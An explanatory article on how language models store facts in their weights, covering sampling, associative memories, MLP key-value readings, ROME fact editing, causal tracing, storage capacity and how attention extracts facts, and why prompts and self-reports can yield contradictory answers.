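# How language models store knowledge in their weights, and why different prompts can get contradictory answers

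## Weights, prompts and the argument about contradictory answers

A large language model is a computer program that takes some text and computes which words are likely to come next. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude use this to produce answers, essays and code. The model has no list of facts to consult. What it learned in training is stored as a very large collection of numbers, which have an effect only when the program runs on a particular piece of text. People often cite this design to explain why one model can give contradictory answers to what looks like the same question, and why nobody should take its statements about itself at face value.

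The numbers are the model's *weights*, or parameters. Training adjusts them, and they stay fixed while the model answers. The *prompt* is all the text the model is given before it writes, including the user's question, earlier turns of the conversation, and often instructions the user never sees. The text the model then writes is the *continuation*. The model reads and writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words.

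### From a prompt to a sampled word

Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a language model splits the text into tokens and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, each layer has two main parts. *Attention heads* copy information from earlier token positions to the current one, so the vector at "is" can include information from "capital" and "France". An *MLP layer* ("multilayer perceptron", also called a feed-forward layer) then processes each position separately. *Notes on the Mathematical Structure of GPT LLM Architectures* (2024) represents the text as a table with one row per token. The MLP layer handles each row alone, while attention works across rows, with a mask that blocks information from later tokens.

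In the original transformer, described in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), each MLP layer multiplied a vector of 512 numbers by a matrix of weights to get 2,048 numbers, set the negative ones to zero, and multiplied the result by a second matrix to get back to 512. The two matrices together had about two million weights, and matrices like these hold many of the associations a model learns.

At the last position the network converts its final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, call these scores logits and write them as *u*. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities:

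$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/T}}$$

*T* is the *temperature*, a setting that the operator of the system chooses. Here are invented scores for the France prompt, with the vocabulary cut down to four tokens:

| Next token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 4.0 | 97.5% | 80.9% | 55.9% |
| the | 2.0 | 1.8% | 11.0% | 20.6% |
| a | 1.5 | 0.7% | 6.6% | 16.0% |
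| Lyon | 0.0 | 0.03% | 1.5% | 7.6% |

The network outputs a probability distribution, and the surrounding chatbot software picks a token from it. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) says that people commonly misunderstand this division of labour. The software can always take the most probable token, which is called *greedy decoding*. Jurafsky and Martin point out that greedy decoding is deterministic, so the same model with the same prompt produces exactly the same string every time. But the resulting prose tends to be generic and repetitive, so most systems *sample*, meaning they draw a token at random according to the probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the invented model above would produce "Paris" about four times in five and "Lyon" about once in 67.

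The software then appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again. If it drew "the", the most likely next token might be "city", and "Paris" could still appear two words later. If it drew "Lyon", the network has to continue a text in which Lyon is the capital of France. Later tokens may correct this, but the procedure never removes the word. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) still describes the same loop of scores, softmax, selection and appending.

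Two runs on the same prompt can therefore disagree just because sampling is random. The argument about contradictory answers concerns disagreement that would remain under greedy decoding, when only the prompt changes.

### How training sets the weights

In *pretraining*, the model predicts each token in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. The loss for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Using the probabilities in the middle column of the table, a training text that continues with "Paris" has a loss of 0.21, and one that continues with "Lyon" has a loss of 4.2. A procedure called gradient descent then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. The model picks up facts as a by-product. For example, associating "A Room of One's Own" with Virginia Woolf helps it predict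 the end of "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is", one of Jurafsky and Martin's examples.

The training loss doesn't measure whether a text is true, so a novel in which the French government sits in Lyon also adjusts the weights, making "Lyon" more likely in contexts resembling that novel. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) argues that someone who gives a model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words are most likely to follow that sequence, given the statistics of public text. On his account, the model uses the same operation to complete a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the destruction of the ring, even though that answer is fiction. He does allow that a model "stores" knowledge in the sense that an encyclopedia does. *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, makes the narrower claim that the closest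 a model comes to encoding a fact is encoding which kinds of words tend to follow a partly written sequence.

A model that has only been pretrained may well continue a bare question with something other than an answer. Shanahan describes an early remedy in which developers put a hidden preface before the user's question. The preface described a conversation between a human and a clever, knowledgeable AI agent and included a couple of sample exchanges, which made an answer the likely continuation. Current assistants also go through *post-training*. Developers first train the model on instructions paired with good responses, then use people's preferences between responses to make the preferred kind more probable. This changes the weights and gives the assistant a set manner and identity, but the model still works by computing continuations.

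Hidden prefaces are also still used, as *system prompts*. Jurafsky and Martin report that the one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was 1,700 words long. A user who types "What is the capital of France?" into a product with a system prompt like this supplies only a small part of the prompt. Two products built on the same model can put quite different text before the same question.

This text changes the network's activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it runs, but not its weights. The model's own output has the same effect once the software appends it to the prompt. A *chain of thought* works this way, because the reasoning the model writes before its final answer becomes part of the prompt for that answer. Strictly speaking, a model that has written a page of reasoning is responding to a different prompt than if it had answered immediately. Shanahan cites the discovery that just adding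 the words "think step by step" improves performance on reasoning tasks.

A prompt can also supply a fact. *Parametric knowledge* is what a model can produce from its weights alone, without help from the prompt or a search tool. *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (2020) separated this knowledge from information in the prompt by giving models fill-in-the-blank questions with and without added documents. Suppose a prompt opens with an invented news report that France has moved its capital to Lyon, and the model completes "The capital of France is" with "Lyon". That answer contradicts the one it gives without the report, but the contradiction is not evidence of a conflict in the weights.

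### Databases, and models as databases

A database, by contrast, might store Dante's birthplace as a record with three fields: Dante, born-in, Florence. Every query for that fact reads that record, so if an editor corrects it, every later query returns the correction. But *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) notes that a knowledge base has only one way of querying a relation. If the relation is named "works-For", a user who asks for "is-working-for" gets nothing.

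A language model accepts a question in any wording, and *The Life Cycle of Knowledge in Big Language Models* (2023) says it will always "guess" an answer, even where training never supplied one. Post-training has since made assistants decline some questions. A model also has no single record of a fact to correct. Researchers have methods for editing one fact in a model's weights, but *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that such edits do not reliably carry over to related facts. A database can also hold inconsistent copies of a fact if a careless designer stores it in two tables, but an engineer can find both copies by searching for them.

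The idea that a language model might serve as a database goes back to Petroni and colleagues. They turned facts into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and counted a model as knowing a fact if it could fill the gap. Their best model, BERT-large, had 340 million weights and predicted missing words anywhere in a sentence. On about 34,000 facts from Wikidata, its top guess was right 32.3% of the time. Its accuracy was 74.5% for one-to-one relations such as "capital of" and 24.3% for relations with many possible answers on both sides. On a smaller set of birthplaces, birth dates and places of death, BERT-large got only 10.5% right, but a conventional system for extracting facts from text got 7.6%, even with generous help.

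Wording was already a problem for this definition of knowing. For some relations, the researchers found that some sentences elicited the same facts better than others, and they concluded that their scores were a lower bound on what the models knew. In one of their examples, BERT-large completed "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in" by ranking Rome just above the correct answer, Florence, though the two probabilities were equal at the precision reported. A small change in wording would presumably be enough to reverse the order.

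In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) used ordinary questions instead of gaps to fill. The model, T5, had to answer trivia questions without consulting any documents, which they compared to a closed-book exam. On TriviaQA, a standard test set, its score rose from 29.1 with 220 million weights to 50.1 with 11 billion, and to 60.5 after extra training on restoring blanked-out names and dates. That was competitive with systems that looked answers up. The researchers acknowledged that the model spread its knowledge through the weights "in an inexplicable way", that it produced realistic-looking answers when unsure, and that nothing in the training objective guaranteed it would learn any particular fact.

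Others challenged the comparison with databases more directly. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) put a misleading word before questions that BERT-large had answered correctly, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". It also added negations to the original test sentences. A review, *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), describes the resulting fall in BERT's accuracy as precipitous. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) found that the model BART had trouble both remembering details and answering questions from the details it did remember, an early hint that a model can store a fact in its weights and still fail to produce it. Razniewski, Yates and colleagues (2021), in *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases*, concluded that models were no substitute for explicit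 knowledge bases but could help people extend and curate them. *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?* (2024) adopts a 2022 list of five abilities a model would need to serve as a knowledge base, including consistency across equivalent wordings.

BERT and T5 are tiny by current standards, and their scores are only of historical interest. Today's much larger models still have no single record of a fact that every answer about it must draw on.

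### The argument in steps

The case for expecting contradictions, and for distrusting what a model writes about itself, runs as follows.

1. What a model has learned in training exists only as weights.
2. In use, it comes out only as the continuation of a prompt.
3. Different prompts draw on different learned associations, and some of these associations conflict.
4. So one model can give contradictory answers about the same matter.
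5. A model produces statements about itself in the same way as any other text.
6. So those statements are not, by themselves, good evidence about the model.

Steps 1 and 2 are facts about the design, as long as they are read as describing only the model itself. A chatbot with a search tool or saved notes about its user also has facts outside the weights, which reach the network through the prompt. Step 2 includes the words "in use" because researchers with access to the network can also inspect its activations without waiting for it to write anything.

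Step 3 mixes a fact about how models are designed with claims that need evidence. A different prompt certainly sets off a different computation, but both computations could rely on the same association for a given fact. Some experiments do suggest that different kinds of question depend on different weights. The step also assumes that training has put incompatible claims about the same matter into one set of weights, which researchers call *intra-memory conflict*. Whether this happens depends on the training texts and on what the network learns from them.

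Step 4 then follows easily, because it requires only that different prompts can get contradictory answers. We would have to measure how often current models contradict themselves, and on what sorts of question.

Step 5 is true in one sense by design. A model generates a *self-report*, a statement about its own origin, abilities, reasons, confidence or internal states, token by token in the same loop that produced "Paris". But a self-report describes the same network that computes its words, and some of that network's internal state might shape the words in an informative way. A model has *privileged access* to its own states if it can use information about them that an outside observer of its text lacks. The design neither guarantees privileged access nor rules it out, so experiments are needed to test for it.

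Step 6 does not follow from step 5 alone. The loop that produces self-reports also produces the answer "Paris", which deserves trust because texts about the capital of France are plentiful and mostly right. The argument also needs the premise that what a model writes about itself has no comparable connection to the facts about it. That premise could hold for some self-reports and fail for others. For example, post-training can teach a model its name, so a model's report of its name is a different case from its account of how it just added two numbers.

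## How facts are stored in a network's weights

A matrix of weights can return facts without containing a list of them. The simplest design that does this is the *associative memory*, which researchers were already describing in the early 1970s. It pairs a *key*, the vector that goes in, with a *value*, the vector that should come out. To store a pair, multiply every entry of the value by every entry of the key, which gives a grid of products, and add that grid to the matrix. To look something up, multiply the matrix by a query vector *q*:

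$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}, \qquad Wq = \sum_i (k_i \cdot q)\, v_i$$

The dot product $k_i \cdot q$ (the sum of the products of corresponding entries) is large when the key and the query point in similar directions. Every query therefore returns a blend of the stored values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query.

### A worked example

Take three countries as keys: France (1, 0), Italy (0, 1) and Norway (0.6, 0.8). Give each capital its own output slot, so that the multiplication produces one score per city and the highest score wins. The sum of the three products is then

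$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

with rows for Paris, Rome and Oslo.

| Query | Vector | Paris | Rome | Oslo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Italy | (0, 1) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Norway | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Italy, reworded | (0.4, 0.9) | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

Each of the three stored keys retrieves the right capital. But Italy's key overlaps with Norway's, so Oslo scores 0.80 on a question about Italy. If someone words the question differently, the query vector might be (0.4, 0.9). That vector is about 24 degrees from Italy's key and 13 degrees from Norway's, so Oslo scores 0.96 and Rome only 0.90. The same weights still give Rome for the original wording.

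The toy example omits the relation "capital of", and its shift in the query is invented, so it doesn't show how far a rewording moves the vectors in a real network. Real value vectors also overlap, so one weight contributes to many facts. A real network passes its vectors through many layers with nonlinear steps between them, and training also adjusts the vectors themselves.

The two-dimensional example also exaggerates the crowding, although overlap is unavoidable in any network that stores a lot. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* keys at right angles to each other. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved that if the keys point in random directions and overlap slightly, the number of associations a matrix can hold grows roughly with *d*², the number of weights. With vectors of 1,000 numbers, the matrix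 can hold on the order of a million associations instead of 1,000, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Nichani and colleagues also proved that a small transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer can answer every question in an artificial fact-recall task, and that it can store the facts in either layer's weights. In a simplified version of the model, training went through an early stage, which they call the "hallucination" stage, when the answer depended only on the relation. A question about somebody's birth year, for example, would get a plausible year regardless of who the person was.

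### Reading MLP layers as memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that the two matrix multiplications in an MLP layer are almost the same calculation as a lookup in an associative memory. Each row of the first matrix is a key, and the corresponding row of the second matrix is its value. How well the input matches a key determines how much of its value is added to the output.

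"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" tested this idea on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 keys in each layer. Graduate students looked for patterns in the 25 training passages that most strongly activated each of 160 randomly sampled keys, and found at least one pattern for every key. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to surface features, such as "substitutes" as the last word. Keys in the upper layers responded more to topics, and one in the top layer responded to text about television shows.

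The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues converted each one into a ranking of possible next words and checked whether the top-ranked word matched the word that followed in the key's strongest training passage. The match rate was close to zero in the lower layers and rose to 3.5% in the upper ones. Chance would give 0.0004%, so the link is real, but most values don't predict the next word. A typical input also activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's memories, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every memory in it. This fits the blending in the toy example and is evidence against the idea that each memory holds one fact. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses the key-value interpretation when comparing MLP layers with the separate networks that researchers train to pick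 out interpretable features.

### Tracing a fact and moving the Eiffel Tower

Patterns in activations don't show that a layer is responsible for an answer. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for causes with a method called *causal tracing*. They ran a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the first run they left everything alone, recorded every internal state, and noted the probability of "Seattle".
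2. In the second they added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually ruined the answer.
3. In the third they kept the noise but put back one internal state from the first run, to see how much of the probability returned.

They repeated the third run for different positions and layers in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, using 1,000 factual statements. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. MLP outputs at that token accounted for up to 6.6 points, while attention outputs accounted for only 1.6. Meng and colleagues inferred that MLP layers in the middle of the network take in a representation of the subject and add properties of it, which attention later carries to the end of the prompt.

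If that is right, it should be possible to change a fact by changing one of those layers. They wrote an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing, no relation to the city), which treats the second matrix of an MLP layer as an associative memory. The key $k_*$ is the layer's average activation at the end of the subject's name, taken over texts with different openings. An optimisation procedure then finds a value $v_*$ that makes the network produce the new answer. Finally, ROME changes the matrix:

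$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$$

Here *C*, estimated from Wikipedia text, summarises the keys the layer usually receives, and Λ is proportional to the gap between the old output and the desired one. The formula makes $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$ exactly while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible.

The toy matrix shows why that second condition matters. Suppose we change France's capital to Rome by removing the Paris-France product and adding a Rome-France product. The France query now returns Rome, as intended. But the Norway query overlaps with France's key, so its score for Rome rises from 0.8 to 1.4, above Oslo's 1.0, and it returns Rome too.

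Real networks have far more room. Meng and colleagues built a set of false statements called CounterFact and edited 7,500 of them into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. After an edit, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one in 100% of cases for the original wording and 96.4% for rewordings. For similar subjects that the edit should have left alone, the true answer still had the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary retraining affected similar subjects much more. In the larger GPT-J, with 6 billion weights, it taught the new statement perfectly but left the true answer ahead for only 10.3% of the similar subjects.

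The project page for *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* describes an edit that made GPT-J place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even in sentences very unlike the one used to make the edit. Another edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine in GPT-2 XL, and the model then wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, which was not part of the edit. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) lists the internal features that appear and disappear after the Eiffel Tower edit. The new ones include features that respond most strongly to text about Roman history, mythology and the Church, while features for French history drop out. So the edit brings in a range of related associations along with the name of the city.

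These edits work in one direction. Meng and colleagues found that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" needed separate edits. A database record can answer both questions, but here the network appears to hold two associations that training could set differently. (Edits can also fail to reach other kinds of question about the same fact.)

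### Does tracing find where a fact is stored?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing had found the right place, as ROME's success seemed to confirm. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Many seemed to be outside layers 4 to 9, where the popular editing methods worked, with some in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. The researchers then edited each fact at a series of layers to see whether the edit worked better where tracing had found the fact.

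The tracing result didn't predict how well an edit would work. At layer 6, the default for ROME in this model, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised that to 94.8%.

ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation behind these two percentages probably comes from failures at the last layer, and tracing had little left to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained much less of the variation, 58.5% on average, and tracing still never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

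They suggest that information builds up gradually as the vectors pass through the layers, so an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They admit that this is puzzling, because later layers depend on getting the right input from earlier ones. They don't conclude that tracing is useless. It shows where information about the answer is present during a computation, but that turns out not to show where an engineer can best intervene.

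This result weakens one argument for localised storage. A successful edit at layer 6 shows that layer 6 can control the answer, but the original association may still be stored in layer 17. We therefore can't infer where a fact is stored from where an edit succeeds. The tests used short English prompts and models no larger than GPT-J, so we don't know how well the result applies to current systems.

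### Building a memory by hand, and a rival account

Researchers can also study how a network could store facts by constructing one. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) calculated the weights of an MLP directly from a list of keys and values, without training it on the facts. Their design maps each key to a compressed version of its value, then expands that version. It needed 5 to 150 times fewer weights than the construction of Nichani and colleagues, and its size grew with the number of facts at the same rate as a trained MLP's.

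They also found a trade-off between how many facts an MLP can hold and how easily the rest of a transformer can use them. They edited the facts in a one-layer transformer by replacing its entire MLP. The transformer then gave the new facts accurately, and its loss on unrelated tokens rose by only about 3%. This shows that an MLP can work as a replaceable fact store, though training may not separate facts from other functions so cleanly in a large model.

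Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, argue instead that the vector for an entity already contains its attributes, superimposed, and that the MLP selects the one needed to answer the question. The vector for Marie Curie would contain her birthplace, field and nationality, and the word "born" would lead the MLP to select her birthplace. On this account, the facts are still stored in weights, but mostly in the table of vectors that the network learns for its tokens.

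In one experiment, researchers trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 invented subjects. They then froze the MLP, made up a new set of facts, and gave the subjects new vectors that encoded those facts. The frozen MLP answered a substantial share of the new questions correctly. An MLP that had memorised particular facts should have failed, so in this setting it had learned a general way of selecting the requested fact from a subject's vector.

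When Ravfogel and colleagues made the vectors too small to hold every fact, between 78% and 84% of errors gave an attribute of the right subject under the wrong relation. It was as if a question about where someone was born got the place where they worked. By chance, the share would be 0.37%. In the associative toy model, the wrong answer came from a neighbouring country. Ravfogel and colleagues found some errors of that kind too, but far fewer.

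The evidence for real models is weaker. The researchers trained simple linear probes to predict an attribute from a model's internal vector at the end of an entity's name. On facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata that three Llama and Qwen models could already recall, the probes' top prediction was right 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. This shows that the vector contains the attributes in a simple form, but not that the model uses them as the theory predicts. The signal was also much stronger in the middle and later layers than in the initial token vectors, so Meng and colleagues' account could still be right, since the MLP layers along the way could add the attributes to the vector.

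### How much fits into a weight

Researchers measure a model's storage capacity in bits. If a country's capital could be any of 1,024 equally likely cities, learning the right one takes 10 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li, in *Physics of Language Models* (2024), trained models on controlled sets of facts in a form like (USA, capital, Washington D.C.) and estimated that a model can store 2 bits of knowledge per weight. The capital would then use the capacity of five weights, though it wouldn't be stored in any particular five. By this estimate, a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. The estimate of 2 bits per weight held even when they stored each weight in only 8 bits.

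In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated that GPT-type models can memorise about 3.6 bits per weight. They trained models on random data, which has no patterns to learn. A model can predict such data only by memorising it, so the total amount memorised measures its capacity. With ordinary text, a model can also predict well by generalising, which the researchers distinguished from what they call unintended memorisation. As they increased the amount of data, models memorised until they reached capacity, then unintended memorisation fell and the models began to generalise.

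The two numbers measure different things. Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts that a model could use flexibly in later tasks, while Morris and colleagues counted everything a model retained about its training data, whether or not a question would bring it out. It makes sense that the first number is smaller, but the gap of 1.6 bits doesn't show exactly how much capacity it takes to make knowledge usable, because the data and training also differed. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which uses factual capacity to estimate the size of models whose weights are not public, nevertheless treats the later number as a refinement of the earlier one and gives a range of 2 to 4 bits.

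Both estimates also come from controlled experiments, and a model trained on web text may fall well short of them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a 2024 calculation by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata would take around 1,000 billion weights and 100 passes through the data.

### Reciting a passage and using a fact

Some of what a model retains is text rather than facts. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that models reproduce training passages word for word more often when the model is larger, the passage appears more often in the training data, or the prompt is longer. The effect of prompt length makes sense if the preceding words act as the key, because a prompt that contains more of the passage is a better match. A question about the passage uses quite different words and may not match at all.

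An association between a subject and a property has to hold when the wording changes, and training repeatedly on a single sentence is a poor way to produce such an association. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* using invented facts, such as that "Zorvathine" is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained some small Qwen3 models on the same statement repeated in two fixed formats, and others on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and scenarios in which the fact had consequences.

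The researchers then asked new questions, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. They graded the answers strictly, on whether the model reached the right conclusion, and leniently, on whether it at least mentioned the relevant fact. Models trained on the repeated statement scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher on the lenient measure than on the strict one, so they often stated the fact without applying it. With varied examples, the gap was only 3 to 4 points. Repeating the statement for 192 training steps instead of 24 did not consistently improve answers to questions that required applying the fact. Varied wording helped even when the examples contained only restatements and simple questions, with no applications of the fact to copy.

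The toy memory suggests a reason. Suppose training had also included the reworded question about Italy. Raising only the second weight in Rome's row, from 1.0 to 1.1, would fix the mistake. Rome would score 0.99 on the reworded query against Oslo's 0.96, and the original questions about France, Italy and Norway would still get the right answers. Repeating the original question about Italy wouldn't cause that adjustment, since the answer is already right. In a real network, repeating a sentence can also tie the answer to incidental features of its wording. When 24 different texts lead to the same fact, the subject and the property are most of what they have in common. O'Neill and colleagues didn't test this mechanism, but it fits their results.

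Wording mattered even more when the model went on learning. They trained it on twenty facts in sequence and then asked about the first nineteen. With repeated statements, it got 1% of the questions right under strict grading, and with varied examples 46%. A second set of invented facts gave 2.9% and 36.8%. To find out why, they trained models on one original fact followed by ten others, and changed the style of each part separately. These are the scores on the original fact at the end:

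| | Later facts as repeated statements | Later facts as varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original fact as a repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Original fact as varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

How the model had learned the original fact made no clear difference. The repetitive training that came afterwards damaged its memory of the fact. Drilling one sentence changed the weights more than the same number of steps on varied examples, and bigger changes tend to cause more forgetting, so the damage may have had little to do with the wording itself. The researchers didn't control for the size of the weight changes. Most of the facts they used also contradicted what the model already knew, which may make those facts unusually hard to retain.

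The forgotten facts had left traces. O'Neill and colleagues looked at 54 cases in which a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about an earlier fact. They measured the log-probability that the model gave to a plain statement of that fact. In the median case, 69% of the increase from the original training remained. Most of the wrong answers (68.8%) contained material from a fact that the model had learned later. The researchers note that they didn't show the lost answers could be recovered. They cite some evidence of recovery for edited facts. In 2026, Holmov and colleagues reversed more than 70% of the edits made by ROME and a related method by masking fewer than 10% of the edited weights.

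## How a prompt draws a fact out of the weights

A language model should continue the prompt "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". A model that has learned this fact has also learned both other things about Beats Music and who owns many other companies. To answer correctly, it has to combine the name with the phrase "is owned by", and it has to do this at the word "by", where it computes the scores for the next token.

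Information from "Beats Music" can reach "by" only through attention heads. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used this to work out what information arrives and when. They tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on about 1,200 prompts each, all of which the model completed correctly, so their results describe only successful recall.

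### Following the information

Their method, *attention knockout*, stops the last position from attending to certain earlier positions. They applied it to several neighbouring layers at once, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, because information blocked at a single layer could still get through at the next. Then they measured how far the probability of the right answer fell.

Blocking the words outside the subject's name, such as "is owned by", lowered the probability by 35% to 45% at the layers where the effect was largest. Blocking the name itself lowered it by up to 60%, but at later layers. So information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject does. Geva and colleagues saw the same order in sentences that put the relation before the subject.

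Meanwhile, the early layers build up the subject's vector. The researchers took the vector at the last token of the subject's name and converted it into a ranking of the whole vocabulary, as if it were the network's final output. For "Iron Man", the top tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Ultron", "comics", "armor" and "Stark". To measure this across many subjects, they collected the less common words in Wikipedia paragraphs about each one and counted how many of the top 50 tokens were among them. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. When they instead averaged the initial vectors for the tokens in the name, the share was 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J.

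Most of the increase came from MLP layers. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers in GPT-2 at the subject's last token cut the share at layer 40 by about 88%, while switching off the attention layers instead cut it by less than 30%. Geva and colleagues call this process *subject enrichment*. In "Beats Music is owned by", enrichment can't depend on the question, because the subject comes first and information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The network brings up many attributes of Beats Music whether the next words concern its owner, founders or headquarters.

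The last position then has to get one attribute out of this mixture. The researchers converted what each attention layer added to the vector at that position into a ranking of tokens. In GPT-2, the top token in at least one attention layer was the model's eventual answer for 68.2% of the prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. When they blocked the last position from reading the subject, the 68.2% fell to 30.2%, and blocking it from reading all the other words had almost the same effect.

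In the subject's own vector, the right answer ranked about 1,000th on average, and attention moved it to first, so the heads weren't just copying the most prominent attribute. Extraction also depended on the subject's enriched vector, since replacing it with the subject's vector from an early layer reduced the extraction rate by up to 50%.

Some of these heads stored facts in their own weights. When attention extracted the answer, the weights of at least one head linked a token in the subject's name directly to the answer in 30.2% of cases in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2, these links were spread over 150 heads. This complicates the idea that MLP layers hold the facts and attention only moves them.

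The three steps (enriching the subject, passing on the relation and extracting the attribute) don't describe every prompt. For almost a third of the prompts, no attention layer had the answer as its top token. Converting vectors into vocabulary rankings is also approximate, particularly in early layers, where the vectors are least like the final ones.

### Adding up the scores

Even a successful extraction adds to what is already in the vector. If $x^{\ell}$ is the vector at some position after layer $\ell$, then

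$$x^{\ell} = x^{\ell-1} + a^{\ell} + m^{\ell}$$

where $a^{\ell}$ is the output of that layer's attention heads and $m^{\ell}$ the output of its MLP. The final vector is therefore a sum of contributions from every layer. The step from the final vector to the scores is close to linear, so researchers can split the score of any candidate answer into contributions from individual parts of the network.

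Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, did this for 106 handwritten prompts about ten relations, mainly in Pythia-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion weights. They also split the contribution of each attention head according to which words it was reading from, and found three types of head:

- *Subject heads* read mainly from the subject's name and raise the scores of things associated with it.
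- *Relation heads* read mainly from the rest of the prompt and raise the scores of many answers of the right type. For "plays the sport of", they promote a range of sports regardless of the athlete.
- *Mixed heads* read from both, and favour the correct answer.

The MLP layers at the last position behave much like relation heads, promoting a whole category of answers. On average, subject heads contributed 18% of the correct answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%. These shares leave out several components that lowered the score. The researchers acknowledge that the boundaries between the types of head are somewhat arbitrary. They classed a head as a subject head if the subject accounted for more than ten times as much of its contribution as the relation did, and used the opposite ratio for relation heads.

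Subject heads often fire when they are irrelevant. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raised the score of "basketball". This usually does no harm, because nothing else in the network is raising the scores of sports. But the effect is visible in the rankings. For "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the top answer was France, followed by Belgium, another country, and then Paris, which is where the tower stands but isn't a country.

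Chughtai and colleagues compare this to checking whether a number is divisible by 6. The number gets one point if it is divisible by 2 and another if it is divisible by 3, and the answer is yes if the total exceeds 1.5. The total always gives the right answer, though neither test is enough on its own.

A sum like this can also come out differently when the wording changes. One of their prompts was "Alan Turing is a professor at the university of". Pythia ranked Manchester first, which the researchers counted as correct, and Cambridge second. Here are invented contributions that would produce that order:

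| Contribution | Manchester | Cambridge | Harvard | computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| Relation heads | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Mixed heads | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| MLP layers | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| **Total** | **6.0** | **5.7** | **3.5** | **2.8** |

Only the mixed heads rank Manchester first. The subject heads alone would give "computer", and the relation heads or the MLP layers alone would give Harvard. Manchester ranks first overall because it scores fairly well in every row.

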